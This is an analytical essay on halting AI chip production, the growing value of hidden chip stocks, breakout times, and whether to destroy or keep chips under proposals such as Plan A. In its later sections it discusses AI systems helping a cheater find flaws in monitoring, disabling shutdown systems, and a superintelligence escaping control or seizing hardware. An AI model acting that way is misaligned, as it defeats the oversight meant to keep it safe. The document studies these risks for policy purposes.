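The draft halt agreement by Scher and colleagues would let factories keep making AI chips. Inspectors would track each chip from the fabrication of its processor and memory, through packaging, testing and assembly, to its installation in a declared facility. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips until they could.

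The agreement's executive council would set any cap on annual production. Owners could replace aging chips and expand modestly for approved uses, but no country could build up a large surplus and then withdraw.

The right cap on replacement chips depends heavily on how long chips last. Replacing 9% of the present 40 million H100-equivalents each year would take 3.6 million chips, about a tenth of the annual rate manufacturers were approaching at the end of 2026. If the council assumed that every chip lasts only three years, it would allow about 13 million a year. Owners would have reason to argue for the shorter life, so the council should release new chips only in exchange for certificates that old ones have been destroyed.

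It should also count computing power rather than chips. If owners replaced 9% of their H100s each year with the same number of B200s, which are more than twice as fast, total computing power would grow by about 11% in the first year.

The draft treats chip-making equipment more strictly than chips. Sales of chips between member countries would normally get approval, but transferring equipment would require the consensus of the executive council. Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment because a chip lasts a few years, while a factory can produce chips for many years after its owner leaves the agreement.

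If governments could not monitor production or prevent smuggling, their fallback would be to stop making new AI chips. This would reduce the risk of diversion but give up the benefits of new chips for permitted work. Inspectors would still have to visit factories that make other products, such as smartphone chips, but they could recognize an AI chip by its large high-bandwidth memory and its circuits for multiplying matrices.

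If production ended, the stock would shrink slowly. At 9% a year, 40 million H100-equivalents would fall to 25 million after five years and 16 million after ten, about as much as manufacturers had sold by September 2025. A permanent ban that relied on wear alone would therefore leave much computing power in place for at least a decade.

### What hidden chips would be worth later

Two numbers determine how the power of a hidden stock changes. The first is the share of chips that fail each year (a). The second is the factor by which the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls each year (g).

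1. After one year, a share 1 − a of the chips still works.
2. Training the same model takes 1/g as much computation, so each working chip is worth g of the original ones.
3. The effective power of the stock is therefore multiplied by g(1 − a) each year, and by [g(1 − a)]ᵗ after t years.

With a = 9% and g = 3, the yearly factor is 3 × 0.91 = 2.73, so the stock's effective computing power doubles roughly every eight months. Suppose an owner hides 1,000 H100s. After five years, about 620 still work, but together they can do what about 150,000 could have done at the start.

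Wear outweighs the gains measured by g only if g(1 − a) is below 1, where a is the failure rate. At a failure rate of 9%, g would have to be below 1/0.91, or about 1.1. If a lack of spare parts raised the failure rate to 20%, g would only have to be below 1.25.

Better methods would also weaken the legal limit on training. After five years at g = 3, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that would take 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, about half the computation used to train a current frontier model. Governments would have to keep lowering the training limit, and the 16-chip limit with it, to prevent models with the same abilities.

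A hidden project would still fall behind if legal development continued at its present speed. Developers have increased the computation used to train frontier language models fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. With g = 3, their effective computation would grow 15-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for the hidden chips.

### How fast training methods have improved

The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, which Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* summarizes. The researchers compared 231 language models of different dates and sizes to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computation. They estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. That gives an estimate for g of 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

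*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this figure with two similar ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei was guessing and Gundlach and colleagues worked from the prices of AI models, corrected for cheaper hardware.

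A newer experiment gives a lower rate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of published training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

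These models used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the draft's limit, so the result may not hold for larger ones. Patel and Han think careful data selection matters less for large models, which would make 1.9 too high. But they also think better designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, a benefit that small tests can't measure. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, similarly notes that many innovations help little in small runs and more in large ones. A hidden project with few chips might therefore gain less from new methods than a large company would.

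The highest estimate of how quickly the training computation needed to match an earlier model falls is in the title of a forum post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. A reply points out that this measure omits the computation models use to answer questions, which is large for newer reasoning models.

Progress at any of these rates must end eventually. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes the cost of running a model of a given ability as falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, but suggests that models below some size are probably too small to have strong general abilities. The formula is therefore more useful for the first five or ten years of a ban than for a permanent one.

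### OpenAI's figures from November 2026

New data from OpenAI suggest that progress has sped up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

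This does not mean that g is seven times as high, because loss also falls when a developer uses more computation or data, and the published record does not separate these from better methods. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and much more computation almost at once. If so, part of the acceleration came from OpenAI catching up after a delay.

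The measure also omits the later stage of reinforcement learning (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). This is a large omission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, even though OpenAI's models improved a great deal. He also notes that the test sample was small and that a change in how the models divide text into tokens may have distorted the results.

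The data are a good reason to doubt that progress will stay at its historical average, but they do not provide a replacement for g = 3.

### How a ban on research would change the rate

The research ban that Scher and colleagues propose is meant to bring g close to 1. Rahman considers a partial reduction more realistic and, after corresponding with them, assumes that training methods would improve by 50% a year, or g = 1.5. The 50% figure is a judgment, since nobody has tried such a ban.

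The table shows what each rate would mean for hidden chips if 9% failed each year.

| g | Basis | Change in power per year | After five years | Failure rate needed to cancel progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No progress | × 0.91 | × 0.62 | 0% |
| 1.1 | Break-even | × 1.0 | × 1.0 | 9% |
| 1.5 | Rahman's assumption for a ban | × 1.4 | × 4.7 | 33% |
| 1.9 | Patel and Han's small models | × 1.7 | × 15 | 47% |
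| 3 | Historical estimate | × 2.7 | × 150 | 67% |
| 4 | Amodei's guess | × 3.6 | × 640 | 75% |

A ban that halved g from 3 to 1.5 would reduce the five-year gain in hidden chips' power from 150-fold to less than fivefold, but their power would still grow every year.

Progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average rate doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. If chips wear out at 9% a year, offsetting one discovery of that size would take 21 years. They also worry about approaches other than deep learning, which might need far less computation. A research ban would not remove methods that companies had already discovered and kept secret, and a hidden project might obtain them. It could, however, make some discoveries less likely, because researchers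 barred from large training runs would find it hard to test methods that work only at large scale.

Slower progress makes long secret training runs more worthwhile. At present, a developer who trains one model for years will lose to one who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money. Suppose these grow at a combined continuous rate r and the model must be ready by a fixed date. A run of length T has to start T before that date, so its total useful computation is proportional to T × e^(−rT), which is greatest when T = 1/r. Rahman estimates that the longest run worth doing today lasts about four and a half months. Under a ban in which hardware improved by 6% a year, methods improved by 50% and spending grew by 3%, it would last about two years. A run that long would give inspectors more time to catch it, but it would need fewer chips.

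### Halon

Governments have ended production of a good before and left some industries to rely on the existing stock. Halons are gases that put out fires without damaging equipment, but they deplete the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, developed countries stopped making them for firefighting at the end of 1993, and developing countries did so by 2010. Owners could generally keep the halons they had, and recyclers recover the gas from old systems for aircraft, military vehicles and other uses where it is hard to replace.

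The stock has lasted more than 30 years since rich countries ended production, and airliners still carry halon to protect their engines and cargo holds. Technical advisers to the protocol have projected that civil aviation could run short sometime between the early 2030s and about 2050. The range is wide partly because nobody knows exactly how much halon is left or how much of it the owners would sell. The European Union helped its most important users by making most others remove their halon systems by the end of 2003.

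Recycling also created opportunities for fraud and error. In 2009, aviation regulators warned that a British supplier had sold contaminated halon for aircraft fire extinguishers.

If governments ended chip production, they could reserve the remaining chips for uses such as medical imaging and weather forecasting, much as they reserved the remaining stock of halon, a fire suppressant, for critical uses. But a hidden stock of chips would be a much bigger problem than a hidden stock of halon, because better algorithms could let the same chips produce more powerful AI over time, while halon doesn't become more effective.

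Halon users have managed for so long because recyclers can reuse the gas. The draft's rule against salvaging chip parts without permission is reasonable while new chips are available. If production ended, governments would probably have to license some repair shops, and inspectors would have to record every processor moved between boards.

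## Whether to destroy the chips or keep them

Governments that can find and shred chips still have to decide how many to shred. David Krueger would get rid of all advanced chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement for a halt would keep most of these chips running under inspection. Plan A, a managed slowdown, would build thousands of times as much computing power but put it where a rival could destroy it. The proposals differ largely because they are based on different expectations about what would happen if an agreement failed.

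### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a country would need to build the forbidden system after deciding to break the ban. The term comes from nuclear policy. The 2015 deal with Iran was meant to extend the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year. Iran took about two-thirds of its centrifuges out of service and stored them under international monitoring. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later put some of the stored machines back to work. In early 2023, a senior Pentagon official estimated Iran's breakout time at about 12 days.

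For AI, one part of breakout time is the length of the training run. A million H100-equivalents, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would take about 12 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the computation used to train a current frontier model. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, so the table also shows a run 100 times as large.

| Who has the chips | H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | Time to 10²⁹ FLOP |
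|---|---|---|---|
| A secret project with 0.5% of today's stock | 200,000 | 58 days | 16 years |
| A secret project with 2.5% | 1 million | 12 days | 3 years |
| China, with 10% | 4 million | 3 days | 10 months |
| The United States, with 72% | 29 million | 10 hours | 40 days |

The real breakout times would be longer. A government would first have to expel the inspectors, reconnect the chips and prepare the training run, and its first attempt might fail.

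Destroying some of the chips would not help much. If the United States shredded 90% of its chips, the rest could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in four days, compared with 10 hours for all of them now. To make it take a year, the country could keep only about 32,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.1% of what it has now.

### The case for destruction

The argument for destroying the chips has four premises:

1. The ban will probably break down at some point.
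2. A country that still had its chips could then break out within weeks.
3. Rebuilding the chips and factories would take years, which would give other governments time to respond.
4. Inspectors can find nearly all the chips, so a secret project could not keep many.

There is some reason to expect a breakdown. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, reports that another team member puts the chance of an international slowdown collapsing or seriously degrading within ten years at about 50%. Scott Alexander points out in *Introducing Plan A* that among past agreements, the START treaties lasted for decades, while the Iran deal barely survived two years.

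The short breakout time follows from the table, at least if superintelligence needs no more than about 10²⁹ FLOP and the country breaking out is the United States.

If governments destroyed every chip but left the factories alone, manufacturers could replace the whole stock in a year at their late-2026 pace of about 10 million H100-equivalents a quarter. Once production was running, they could make the first million in nine days. Destroying chips therefore achieves little unless governments also close or dismantle the factories.

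A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A suggested that governments go further and destroy many of the chips, the factories, the most advanced lithography machines and the equipment for making those machines, and break up the teams that know how to use them. The commenter guessed that rebuilding all this and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years, but gave no calculation. TSMC's first factory in Arizona took less than four years from the start of construction to mass production, but all its suppliers were still in business. The lithography machines took about two decades to develop, though engineers could probably do it faster a second time. A decade therefore seems plausible if governments also destroy the machines and break up the engineering teams, but too long if they demolish only the factories.

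Krueger made a broader argument in his April 2026 essay *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*. He objects to a documentary that presented only two choices, strict government surveillance or unrestricted AI, and thinks removing the hardware would avoid both. Governments might have to watch former chip industry workers, but not the whole population. He also thinks consumers would lose little besides AI, because phones and laptops have not improved much in a decade. The essay leaves unclear whether he would close TSMC entirely, which one reader asked about because phones and laptops need its chips too.

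According to Krueger, delay makes the plan less effective because chips spread and models improve. He fears that governments would then either gradually adopt mass surveillance as dangerous AI became cheaper to build, or react to a sudden disaster by bombing data centers. He regards the United States as the main obstacle to an agreement because it is ahead and racing hardest. The United States would also have the most influence over whether the plan went ahead, because the most important parts of the supply chain are there and in Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany.

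The premise about finding the chips is the weakest, and Krueger expects the effort to miss some. If inspectors missed 1.5% of today's stock and one government controlled all the missed chips, that government could still reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 19 days, even after everyone had shredded their declared chips. But destruction would greatly reduce the number of countries able to break out, and it would prevent an open breakout using the declared stock.

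### The case for keeping the chips

Destroying the chips would end the medical, scientific and commercial uses that a ban could otherwise allow. The chips cost about $700 billion, and Scher and colleagues considered destroying them less politically viable than inspection.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that Plan A's authors sympathize with a full shutdown but have similar doubts about winning support for it and think it would be unstable. The gap in political difficulty between the two may be smaller than it looks. The commenter who proposed dismantling the supply chain guessed that announcing Plan A would cause a stock-market crash 30% to 50% as large as dismantling would, because investors would fear that the first pause might never end. Another participant thought this estimate was too high. One of Plan A's authors replied that a government willing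 to adopt Plan A might well be willing to dismantle the supply chain, and that dismantling it was "plausibly as good or better".

Keeping the chips also allows AI systems to help with alignment research. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's co-authors, puts the chance of a great future at 95% if governments carry out Plan A well for ten years. It gives 50% for a ten-year slowdown that relies on crude limits on computing power with no exception for safety research, and 20% for no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, but they show how much Plan A depends on AI doing useful safety work. That benefit is much smaller if AI systems would give wrong answers about alignment, as Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expects. He prefers a shutdown.

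### The hedge against a cheater

Another reason to keep chips is that someone else may be hiding some. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and one government has secretly kept 1 million of them. That government has 5% of the total while the other 19 million exist, but it would have 100% if everyone else destroyed theirs.

The cheater's chips need 12 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in both cases, so the change is less alarming than it looks. The other 19 million chips are a useful hedge only if the governments that followed the rules can use them to reduce the danger.

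| What they could do | How it might help | Would it break the ban? |
|---|---|---|
| Train a more powerful model | It might overtake the cheater's | Yes |
| Use existing models to invent better training methods | It would speed up a later restart | Yes, if the ban covers research |
| Use existing models to search records and satellite images | It might find the hidden site | No |
| Use existing models for cyber defense and medicine | It might limit attacks by a moderately advanced AI | No |
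| Study alignment | It might make any later system safer | Not if the ban exempts the work |

Training a rival model would make the most use of the extra chips. If 19 million chips could work together, they would do in about 15 hours what takes the cheater 12 days. But the other governments would have to discover the cheating in time and then train a model themselves, which the ban forbids. The agreement could make an exception that allowed them to restart training after a proven violation, though this would start an open race with the cheater.

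Whether that race would help depends on why governments wanted the ban. A second project might protect them if they feared that one country would use superintelligence to dominate the others, but it would add to the danger if they feared that nobody could control superintelligence. Scher and colleagues mainly fear a loss of control, so the hedge is a poor reason to keep chips under the halt they propose.

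The permitted uses are safer but need far fewer than 19 million chips. Analysts searching for a hidden site would probably run out of good records and images before they ran out of computing power.

The threat of a restart might still deter cheating, because a government gains less from a secret project if it expects to lose the race that follows. But the threat would weaken over time. If the cheater's training methods improved threefold a year while everyone else's did not improve, its methods would make up for a 19-fold disadvantage in chips after 2.7 years. At 50% a year, this would take a little over seven years.

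One of Plan A's authors raised a related objection to dismantling the supply chain. A secret project with 100,000 GPUs would give a country little advantage under Plan A, because legal projects would have far more. After a shutdown, the same project might improve its methods by a factor of 10 to 100 during the 2030s and come within a few years of automating AI research. At a failure rate of 9% a year, about 39,000 of the chips would still work after ten years. With the better methods, they could do the work of 390,000 to 3.9 million chips using the original methods.

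The commenter was less worried. They thought espionage had a better than 70% chance of exposing the project, and that countries serious enough to blow up their own factories would then bomb it. They added that a secret AI would find little to take over in a world without large data centers or robot factories, whereas under Plan A it might seize a few percent of an enormous legal stock. This is a good reply only if the AI needs more hardware than it already has to become dangerous.

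One Plan A author's median estimate is that a well-run secret Chinese project would have 0.5% of the world's computing power. A comment on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* quotes an 80% range of 0.1% to 1.4%. In the comments on the LessWrong version of Mowshowitz's post, an author of the plan puts the chance of such a project secretly matching top human experts before 2040 at about 10%, compared with 50% for the deal dissolving or badly degrading. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a co-author's estimate of a 20% chance that a secret project would overtake the legal ones, or come close enough to force the deal to change.

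Destruction is most useful if a deal breaks down openly, because countries would then have no declared chips to race with. It does nothing to stop a secret project that already has chips. If breakdown is the more likely failure, these estimates are a reason to have fewer chips around when it happens. Plan A tries to get the same protection by making sure most of the chips would not survive a breakdown.

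### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments can also respond to a cheater by attacking its project, which requires no AI chips. Krueger points to a paper in which Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's head of superintelligence, argued that countries might go to war to stop superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction". Each power holds back because it expects rivals to sabotage any project that threatens them, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centers.

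Such a threat works only if the attack can come before the project succeeds. With its whole stock of chips, the United States could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 10 hours, and Scher and colleagues' draft would give it 24 hours to admit challenge inspectors. If governments had destroyed the chips and factories, a country that wanted to break out would first have to rebuild a large factory in view of satellites. Its rivals would have years to protest, impose sanctions or negotiate before they considered an attack.

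Keeping the chips does not avoid the risk of war, because Scher and colleagues' draft would also allow the coalition to disrupt forbidden projects. Krueger worries that governments that fail to cooperate peacefully will end up destroying the hardware by force. An early agreement to dismantle it would be safer if all the main powers took part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States merely paused, and did so alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

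### Plan A's data centers within a rival's reach

Under Plan A, countries would keep adding chips during the slowdown but would lose most of them if the deal failed. The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If China caught the United States cheating, it could stop the messages and destroy the American sites, and the United States could do the same to China. Plan A calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

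According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, the data centers' locations are meant to make their destruction likely and war unlikely. The United States could not defend Mongolia against China, so it would destroy its data centers there as it left, to keep China from capturing them. If the sites were farther from the rival, the two countries might fight over them, the owner might hold on to them, or neither might bother to destroy them.

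Some working chips would survive in cold storage, where guards would keep them switched off. The two countries would agree in advance on the size of each reserve, in proportion to what each country had before the deal. Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the aim is to return to roughly the pre-deal situation if the countries start racing again.

Breakout could still be fast if the chips were kept in cold storage. If the reserves matched today's stock and the United States held 80% of them, it could reach 10²⁷ FLOP within about nine hours of getting the chips running. Stored chips would also wear out more slowly than chips in use, while training methods kept improving. If those methods improved by 50% a year, a reserve stored for ten years would be nearly 60 times as useful for training as when it went into storage. To restore the old balance of power, governments would have to shrink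 the reserves every few years.

Plan A needs these precautions because it expands computing power so much. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a Forethought essay by Tom Davidson, says the world's total would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Extra chips are easier to keep from secret projects than better algorithms are, and they would let developers use safer but less efficient methods, such as models that reason in readable text.

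### Forethought's criticisms and the replies

Davidson's main concern is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI and each advance speeds up the next. He uses the authors' own estimate that ten times as much computing power would make this about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, with 100 times the computing power, the explosion would be 25 times as fast, so a process that would have taken a year could take two weeks. If the deal broke down in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast, and the same process could take less than a day.

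The AI Futures Project's current estimate is slightly higher, at sixfold for each factor of ten, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If that range held across the whole 10,000-fold increase, the process would be between 150 and 4,100 times as fast. These figures are probably too high because some steps take a fixed time, as a commenter points out in the LessWrong discussion of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. More chips will not speed up an experiment that needs a week to give a result. But even a 25-fold speedup would leave governments very little time to react.

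Davidson sees three weaknesses in the threat of mutual destruction:

- **Detection.** If inspectors took several days to notice cheating, the explosion might already be over. The cheater could also copy its models and methods to another site before its data centers were destroyed. Millions of expert-level AI systems could help it find flaws in the monitoring.
- **Speed.** The cheater could secretly disable the shutdown system, disrupt its rival's military and fly in troops to defend the data centers. With a third major power, such as Europe, each country might have to rely on a rival to destroy the third one's chips.
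- **Will.** A country that caught a cheater might decide not to act, because it would lose its own data centers as well.

He worries most about whether countries would be willing to enforce the deal, and this does seem the hardest of the three problems to fix. Nuclear deterrence works because each country expects retaliation if it attacks. Under Plan A, the same expectation would discourage a country from enforcing the deal. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centers and lose its own, or keep its own and join the race. To prevent quick rebuilding, both sides would also have to destroy their new factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

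Cold storage makes the problem worse. Davidson calculates that in 2040 China would have about half as much computing power as the United States, but only a tenth as much after both sides fell back on their reserves. China would therefore have a reason not to enforce the deal, and the United States might be tempted to accuse China falsely. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat of destruction more believable, but a false alarm could wreck both countries' economies.

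False alarms are a problem even when people make the decision. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that radar can show whether a country has launched missiles, whereas experts might disagree about whether an AI project was dangerous. A government might also trigger the destruction for unrelated reasons, such as its own economy depending less on AI. Dave Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* adds that nuclear forces can survive a first strike, while exposed data centers would tempt each side to seize or destroy the other's first.

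The team behind Plan A accepts much of the criticism. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* lists Davidson's essay among the constructive critiques. The AI Futures Project adds that a version of Plan A limiting computing power instead of algorithms would be easier to enforce. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* concedes that the extra chips could easily make a failed slowdown more dangerous than no slowdown. It proposes that the owner destroy its own sites as it leaves, which would avoid bombing but still require a government to act first. One author responded to the complaint that the deal has no procedure for settling disputes by saying that even a loosely structured deal would be much better than the current situation.

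Davidson leans toward pausing hardware growth and letting software advance slowly, partly because governments could add chips later if needed but would find it very hard to destroy trillions of dollars' worth once they were built. The same reasoning applies to a halt or a permanent ban. Stopping production early leaves governments more options than letting the stock grow while they argue about what to do with it.

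### The last smallpox virus

Governments have faced a similar choice over smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared eradicated in 1980. More than 70 laboratories held the virus in the mid-1970s, but by 1984 only two did, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. The organization's members agreed in 1996 to destroy the remaining stocks on 30 June 1999, but they have repeatedly postponed doing so, and the United States and Russia still have the virus.

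Supporters of destroying the smallpox virus feared an accident. In 1978, after smallpox had stopped spreading naturally, the virus killed a woman who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England. Supporters of keeping the virus wanted to develop drugs and better vaccines in case somebody had a secret stock. They had good reason to worry, because a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons program said after defecting that the program had produced tons of the virus. In 2014, workers clearing out a US government storage room near Washington found forgotten vials of it.

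Keeping an official stock is a better hedge against hidden ones for smallpox than for chips. A drug tested on the official virus would also work against a hidden stock, and the United States has approved two smallpox drugs since 2018. Chips in a declared facility would offer similar protection only if they helped researchers find a defense against superintelligence or a reliable way to control it.

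Destroying the smallpox virus would also achieve less than it once would have, because a laboratory might be able to rebuild it. In 2018, Canadian scientists described how they had rebuilt the related horsepox virus from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. Nobody can rebuild an H100 from a published description without an advanced factory, so destroying chips and factories would cause a much longer delay than destroying the virus would.

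The delays over smallpox also suggest that if governments kept chips under guard and planned to decide later, they might never decide. A halt that used cold storage could set a date on which inspectors would destroy the chips unless all the main parties agreed to keep them.

### Rearmament without nuclear weapons

The economist Thomas Schelling, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on conflict and cooperation, questioned in 2009 whether abolishing nuclear weapons would make the world safer, since countries would still know how to build them. He expected a dozen or so countries to plan how to rebuild quickly and how to seize or destroy their rivals' facilities. In a crisis, each would fear finishing second, because the first country with a few bombs could threaten or attack the rest.

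Governments could be nervous in a world without AI chips for the same reason. They would still know how to train large models and might keep engineers and factory plans ready. A country that lost a war or feared an attack might start making chips again, and its rivals would then feel pressure to do the same.

The danger depends on how quickly and how equally countries could rebuild. Schelling was thinking of countries that could produce bombs quickly, while a ruined chip industry might need a decade to rebuild. But Krueger puts Samsung and Intel only a few years behind TSMC, and China's leading manufacturer further behind. If governments destroyed only TSMC's factories, the United States and South Korea would have a head start over China. An agreement to dismantle the industry would have to cover all these companies, and China would probably also ask for limits on American engineers and equipment.

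In 1984, the writer Jonathan Schell proposed abolishing nuclear weapons but keeping the ability to rebuild them, so that nobody could gain much by cheating. Keeping AI chips in cold storage rests on the same idea. It is less convincing for AI, because a country with one secret bomb still has to fear the bombs its rivals could build, whereas a country with superintelligence might be able to stop them from building anything. If the system escaped its makers' control, the threat of retaliation would not deter it.

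### If the ban is permanent

If governments destroyed the chips and factories during a halt, they could delay a restart by a decade or more after learning how to build superintelligence safely. Keeping the chips preserves the option to restart, which is more valuable the more likely governments think they are to want it.

Under a permanent ban, keeping the chips in cold storage would have no legitimate use. It could serve only as insurance against cheating, and the ban would forbid using the chips to build a rival superintelligence even if cheating came to light. Plan A's arrangements do not carry over either. According to Axios, Plan A is based on the view that people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it, so it plans growth in computing power as preparation for superintelligence.

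A permanent ban would also have to last much longer. If the estimated 50% chance of failure in the first ten years applied to each later decade, the chance of a ban surviving for 50 years would be about 3%. The risk might fall as countries got used to the ban, or rise as their leaders forgot why they had agreed to it. Either way, governments should expect at least one serious crisis under a ban with no end date, and a ten-year rebuilding time would give them a chance to restore the agreement before anyone could build superintelligence.

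The remaining reason to keep chips would be to run existing AI models. That does not require the whole stock, and in the long run it may not require chips that can train models. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* mentions chips with a finished model built into the hardware, which could run only that model. If manufacturers could make enough of these, governments could replace ordinary AI chips with them and shred the old ones. Until then, governments enforcing a permanent ban could keep the chips that hospitals, laboratories and other approved users needed, destroy the surplus, and close the factories that make more.

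Secret projects would still be a danger, and a permanent ban would give them much longer than the decade or so that Plan A estimates one would need. Closing the factories would make it harder for such a project to replace worn-out chips, but inspectors would have to keep searching for as long as any hidden chips still worked.
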